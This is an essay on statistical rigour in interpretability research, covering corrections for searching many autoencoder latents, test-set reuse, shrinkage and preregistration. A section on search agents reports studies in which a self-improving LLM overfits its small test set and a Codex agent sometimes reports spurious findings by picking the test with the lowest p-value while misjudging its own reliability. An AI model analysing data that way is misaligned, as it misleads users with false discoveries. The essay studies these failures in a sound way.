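To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, the researcher would divide the 80 templates into 16 blocks of five templates (25 prompts) each. For each of the 12,870 ways to split the blocks in half, the researcher would use 200 prompts to choose the latent with the highest correlation and the other 200 to rank it among all the latents. The estimate is the share of splits in which the chosen latent ranks below the median.

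If no latent is related to threats, this share should be about 50%. In the invented search it would be about a third, assuming the latents are independent and one is real. On 200 prompts, the latent with the overall correlation of 0.27 has an average score of only 3.8, while the best score from luck alone is still 4.14. The real latent therefore wins only about a third of the splits, and when it does, it almost always ranks above the median on the other half. Lucky latents win the remaining splits and fall below the median on the other half in half of them.

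The invented latent would therefore miss Bailey and colleagues' 0.05 cutoff by a wide margin, despite its p-value of 0.001. This is because the procedure assesses a choice made with 200 prompts, while the researcher used 400. Bailey and colleagues recognise this limitation and recommend twice as much data as the selection itself requires. With 800 prompts and the same correlation, the probability would drop to about 2.5%.

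In their examples, the probability was 55% for the best of the 8,800 seasonal rules on random prices, and 13% after they added a real monthly pattern to the prices. A probability of one third lies between the two, as we would expect for a search that contains one real latent but often misses it on half of the data.

Even a low probability would be weak evidence about the latent. Most of the 32,768 latents are unrelated to threats, so their median correlation is close to zero, and a latent with a correlation of only 0.02 on the other half of the prompts would rank above the median. The measure is therefore little more than the chance that the chosen latent's correlation is negative on that half. It can help a researcher decide whether 400 prompts are enough to choose a latent reliably, but it does not replace the p-value.

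### Changes that none of the methods cover

All three methods account only for chance in which prompts were sampled, and treat the model and the autoencoder as fixed. A p-value of 0.001 therefore applies to this autoencoder on other prompts of the same kind. If the researcher retrained the autoencoder from another random starting point, the new one might have no matching latent or split the concept among several latents. Accounting for that variation would require training several autoencoders and repeating the search on each. A claim about language models in general would also require testing other models, and the 400 prompts would then provide only one observation per model.

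The autoencoder also has to be independent of the data used to test its latents. Carlson states this condition explicitly and meets it by using an autoencoder that others had already trained on separate text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained its own autoencoders, so it split 1,200 sequences into 60% for training, 20% for scoring the latents and 20% for testing the ones it selected.

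If the researcher trained the autoencoder on the same 400 prompts but without their labels, shuffling the labels would still be a valid test of whether the latents and labels are related on these prompts, because training didn't use the labels. But the latents may fit those particular prompts and fire differently on new ones, so the correlation of 0.27 may not hold on new prompts. If the researcher trained several autoencoders and kept the one with the best correlation, the test would be invalid unless each shuffle repeated that choice.

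A result caused by a flaw in the data can pass all of these tests. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, deliberately gave a trading strategy access to future prices. The strategy reached a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting, because its simulated profits were far too large and consistent to be luck. The same would happen in the search for threats if the researcher had ended every threat, but no other prompt, with an exclamation mark. The latent for exclamation marks would have a correlation close to 1 and would rank first on either half of the prompts.

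## Fresh data, and searches that go unrecorded

White needed a bootstrap because a market has only one history, but a researcher studying a language model can write more prompts. In the invented search for a latent that responds to threats, the researcher could choose the latent using the first 400 prompts, then write 400 new ones and test only that latent on them. The second measurement needs no correction for the 32,768 candidates, so most of the methods borrowed from finance begin to look unnecessary.

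### Choosing on one set and measuring on another

Measuring the selected latent again on new prompts removes the winner's curse. The noise in the new estimate is independent of the original selection, so it averages zero and the estimate is unbiased. Nikolopoulos simulated this by choosing the best of 1,000 worthless trading strategies. The absolute value of the chosen strategy's score averaged 3.48 standard errors on the data used to choose it and 0.80 on later data, which is also the average for a worthless strategy picked at random.

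The drawback is a loss of power. Suppose the threat latent has a true correlation of 0.25 and the other latents are unrelated to threats and independent of each other. The table gives the approximate chance that each procedure finds the threat latent and shows it to be significant at 0.05.

| Procedure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Choose on 200 prompts, test on the other 200 | 27% |
| Use all 400 prompts, correct for 32,768 latents | 63% |
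| Choose on 400 prompts, test on 400 new ones | 80% |
| Choose the best ten on 400 prompts, test those on 400 new ones | 93% |
| Use all 800 prompts, correct for 32,768 latents | 99% |

Splitting the existing prompts loses more than half of the statistical power, because the researcher has less data for both choosing and testing. Even when new prompts are available, pooling them with the old ones and correcting for the search works better. But the correction needs a complete list of candidates. The best reason to prefer a split is that it works for any search, including one in which the researcher followed hunches and kept no records.

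### When new prompts add little

New prompts don't help when the scarce data are demographic groups or models. Robbani's search over attention heads used survey answers from 18 to 33 demographic groups, and more prompts about the same groups would not have raised that number. Similarly, testing a claim about how training changes models requires new models. OpenAI's evidence for the "toxic persona" latent was strong partly because the researchers also tested the latent on a model they had not used in the search.

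New prompts from the same templates may also share a flaw with the old ones, such as an exclamation mark after every threat. Holding out whole templates is better, and asking someone else to write the new templates is better still.

Splitting the data also can't correct a biased measurement. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied algorithms that assign refugees to cities. Nobody observes how a refugee would have fared in another city, so researchers usually estimate it with a predictive model. They have reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data in which no assignment could beat a random one, and the usual method still gave estimated gains of around 60%. They also constructed examples in which the error persists when choosing and evaluating use separate data and separate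 models, because both models can be biased in the same direction.

Predicting a latent's steering effect on new prompts has the same weakness, so the researcher still has to measure the effect directly.

### Returning to the same test set

Held-out data are no longer an independent test once the researcher uses them to make decisions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who has 10,000 columns of random noise, labels set by coin toss, and 10,000 examples in each of a training set and a held-out set. The analyst keeps a column if its correlation with the label has the same sign on both sets and is at least one standard error from zero on both. About 500 columns pass. The analyst then predicts the label by adding up these columns, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations. This classifier is right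 on 63% of the held-out examples, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new ones.

The columns that pass have an average held-out correlation of only about 0.015, or 1.5 standard errors. But 500 of them add up to a signal of 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6, against noise of √500, or 22.4. With that ratio, a normal variable falls on the correct side of zero 63% of the time.

If a researcher fixes *k* questions in advance and answers them on *n* held-out examples, the largest error grows only in proportion to √(ln *k*/*n*). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that this guarantee becomes exponentially worse in *k* when each question can depend on earlier answers. The guarantee is then useless once there are as many questions as examples.

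Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program called *Thresholdout* between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, it compares the answers from the training and held-out sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out answer with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their simulation, although they used smaller settings than their proof requires.

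In practice, reusing a test set often does less harm than the theory allows. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among 30 training configurations on a validation set with choosing on the test set. On two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same configuration in over 40% of runs. In 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark, choosing on the test set inflated scores by less, on average, than the standard deviation between runs, and the ranking of the architectures barely changed.

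Judging the inflation against that standard deviation is lenient, because averaging over runs reduces noise but not bias. Over 30 runs, the noise in the average drops to 18% of the standard deviation, while the inflation on the image benchmarks stays at about 50%. Thirty configurations are far fewer than 32,768 latents, so the result is more relevant to choosing a layer, where the inflation was also small.

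### Correcting the size without new data

If new data are unavailable, a researcher can still correct the estimated size of an effect. *Shrinkage* pulls each estimate towards the average of all the candidates. If *s* is the estimate's standard error, *v* the variance of the true effects and *m* their average, then

shrunken estimate = *v*/(*v* + *s*²) × estimate + *s*²/(*v* + *s*²) × *m*.

Suppose a researcher ablates 50 latents, and each measured drop in accuracy has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The measured drops average zero and have a variance of 8. Noise accounts for 2² = 4 of that, so the true effects have a variance of about 4. If the largest measured drop is 6 points, the shrunken estimate is 4/(4 + 4) × 6, or 3 points.

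*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and a version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21%. The uncorrected 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so selection had probably done little damage in these data, and much of the improvement may come from reducing ordinary noise.

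If the true effects follow the assumed distribution, the shrunken estimate needs no further correction for selection. The formula above assumes a normal distribution, which poorly describes an autoencoder in which one latent responds to threats and 32,767 do not. The true effects then have almost no variance, so the formula would shrink the selected correlation of 0.27 to almost nothing, even though it is real.

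*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) corrects the winner's score using the fact that it had to beat the runner-up, without assuming a distribution of true effects. Suppose the threat latent scores 5.4 standard errors, the runner-up scores 4.14, and the two are independent. The latent had to score above 4.14 to win, so its score comes from a normal distribution with everything below 4.14 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true score that would make 5.4 the median of this truncated distribution. It is about 5.2, a correlation of 0.26. If the runner-up had scored 5.2, the corrected estimate would be only 2.1, a correlation of about 0.1.

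The correction is therefore negligible when one candidate wins clearly and severe when the top candidates nearly tie. In a near tie, the confidence interval can also become extremely wide. A simpler interval uses the threshold for the whole search. For the threat latent, it extends 4.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a correlation of 0.03 to 0.51. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid interval, which limits the width but guarantees coverage only on average over the candidates that might have won. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals too conservative in their simulations.

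These corrections can matter in practice. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on matching donations to charity, their corrected estimates for the best treatment were below the conventional confidence interval.

### Searches that nobody wrote down

Suppose the researcher recorded all 32,768 latents but had also tried other layers, dropped some templates that showed nothing, and switched from one score to another. The corrected p-value of 0.001 doesn't account for any of this. In the worst case, each unrecorded version counts as a full additional search, so about 45 of them would raise the p-value to 0.05. Trying 26 layers with two scores would be enough. A reader who doesn't know how many versions were tried can still judge whether 45 is plausible.

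*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in auto-interpretability scores. The text corpus even determines which latents can receive a score.

Nikolopoulos argues that the number of candidates in machine learning is often hidden or effectively infinite. Measuring the overlap between the recorded candidates doesn't solve this. In one of his simulations, 400 tuned versions of a model had an effective number of trials of only 2.9, but the best version scored 2.56 standard errors on average, about as high as the best of 50 independent strategies.

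He therefore proposes auditing the whole workflow. The researcher writes every step as code, including data cleaning, tuning and selection, and runs it many times on artificial prices that offer no real profit. Some of these prices are plain noise, and others contain features that could produce false profits in a careless workflow, such as volatile periods or prices that bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes. A workflow that finds significant profits in the test periods has a flaw, such as a step that uses future data. If the workflow passes, the researcher runs it on real prices and compares the winner's score on the data used to choose it with its score on later data.

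In interpretability, the researcher could run the workflow on shuffled labels or a randomised network. But the audit repeats only the choices in the code, so it would leave out a decision to drop a template by hand after seeing the results. Researchers could adjust a workflow until it passes, so Nikolopoulos recommends settling the workflow beforehand and keeping some of the artificial data secret. The audit can also miss real effects. In his simulations, it detected a weak, rare pattern in 4.8% of runs, no more often than it would have flagged pure noise.

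### Agents that search

AI agents can try many more analyses than a person can. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies one kind of automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. The model proposed four rewrites in each round, and every round used the same questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

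In some runs, the whole reported improvement was a search effect. In loops with 16 questions that started from an already good instruction, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0 points. An agent that keeps rewriting a latent's explanation until the score rises would face the same problem.

Hu and Tang could remove the average bias by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth as much computation as the search with 16 questions. But the estimates still had a typical error of 5.7 points, as large as many of the gains.

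Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave OpenAI's Codex agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with harmless changes, such as renamed columns, and another 100 times after the researchers had also shuffled every column to destroy any relationship between them. A "yes" counted as well supported if the average answer on the real data was significantly above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those on shuffled data.

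Five datasets passed both checks. For five of the other six, the agent's average answer was "no", so a typical run would not have made a false discovery. But at least one run on every dataset gave an affirmative answer, and a user could report that run. The agent sometimes found a strong relationship in shuffled data, in some cases because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Its estimates of its own reliability were of little use, since their correlation with the actual variation between runs on shuffled data was only 0.18.

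However, a researcher can have the same agent repeat its search from the start with shuffled labels, which isn't possible with a person. If the real run beats all 99 shuffled runs, the p-value is 0.01, and it accounts for every choice the agent made. Software can also log those choices automatically.

Such a log is less useful as input for the reality check, because the agent does not fix its candidates in advance. The log also has to be stored outside the agent's session. Otherwise a user can launch ten agents, report the most successful one, and publish that agent's complete log, which omits the other nine agents' searches.

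### Patterns too rich to be luck

Many influential results in interpretability are pictures or collections of examples without a p-value. Olah and Jermyn, two Anthropic researchers, defended this kind of evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that some patterns are too complex to be noise, and call this the *signal of structure*. Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope was convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. Their examples from neural networks include the weights between curve-detecting units in an image classifier.

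The arithmetic supports them when the pattern is striking enough. Suppose a simple rule correctly predicts the sign of all 100 weights in a picture. If the signs were random, the probability of this would be 2^−100, or about 10^−30. Even if the researcher had looked at a billion pictures and would have been impressed by any of a trillion simple rules, the probability of such a match would be at most 10^−9. Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning in one of their proofs to show that an analyst whose earlier results fit into *b* bits can raise the probability of an error by a factor of at most 2^*b*.

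But this rules out only luck, and the structure may have another source. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on but can mostly reproduce the image itself. Similarly, autoencoders find readable latents in random networks, and that structure may come from the input text.

Selected examples can mislead even when all of them are genuine. Ten clear latents show that an autoencoder has at least ten clear latents, but not whether the other 32,758 are similar. The texts that activate a latent most strongly may all concern threats, while most of the texts that activate it weakly do not. Both problems would be addressed by showing, next to the chosen examples, a random sample of latents and of texts from across each latent's range of activation strengths. For a less obvious pattern, the researcher could hide the real picture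 among 19 made from randomised networks and ask a colleague to pick it out, with a correct choice giving a p-value of 0.05.

Olah and Jermyn also point out that a study can rigorously measure a quantity that doesn't track what the researcher cares about. No correction for the number of candidates can fix this. They describe a change to their own autoencoder training that looked promising in summary statistics until they inspected the features. Looking at examples is often the quickest way to discover this kind of mistake.

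### Writing the prediction down first

*Preregistration* means publishing or archiving the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. It suits a field where new prompts are easy to produce, because researchers can explore freely and then register one prediction that names the latent, the templates, the score and the threshold. A dated prediction would have settled which of Robbani's two p-values for layer 11 to report, 0.002 if the layer was chosen in advance or 0.066 if it was the best of 32.

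After some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before starting the main study. The exploratory runs had suggested that self-improvement loops reduce real accuracy on a task about banking questions, but in the main study the average loss was only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The prediction that more test questions would reduce the gap between reported and real accuracy was much better supported. After seeing some results, they added more runs and labelled the combined analysis exploratory.

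Preregistration doesn't fix a wrong null hypothesis or a test that measures the wrong quantity, and it is easy to abuse when data are quick to generate. A researcher can write the new prompts, run the test privately, and register the prediction only if it succeeds. A log of every run would expose this if the researcher couldn't edit it. Another safeguard is to have someone else write the test prompts after the researcher has registered the prediction.
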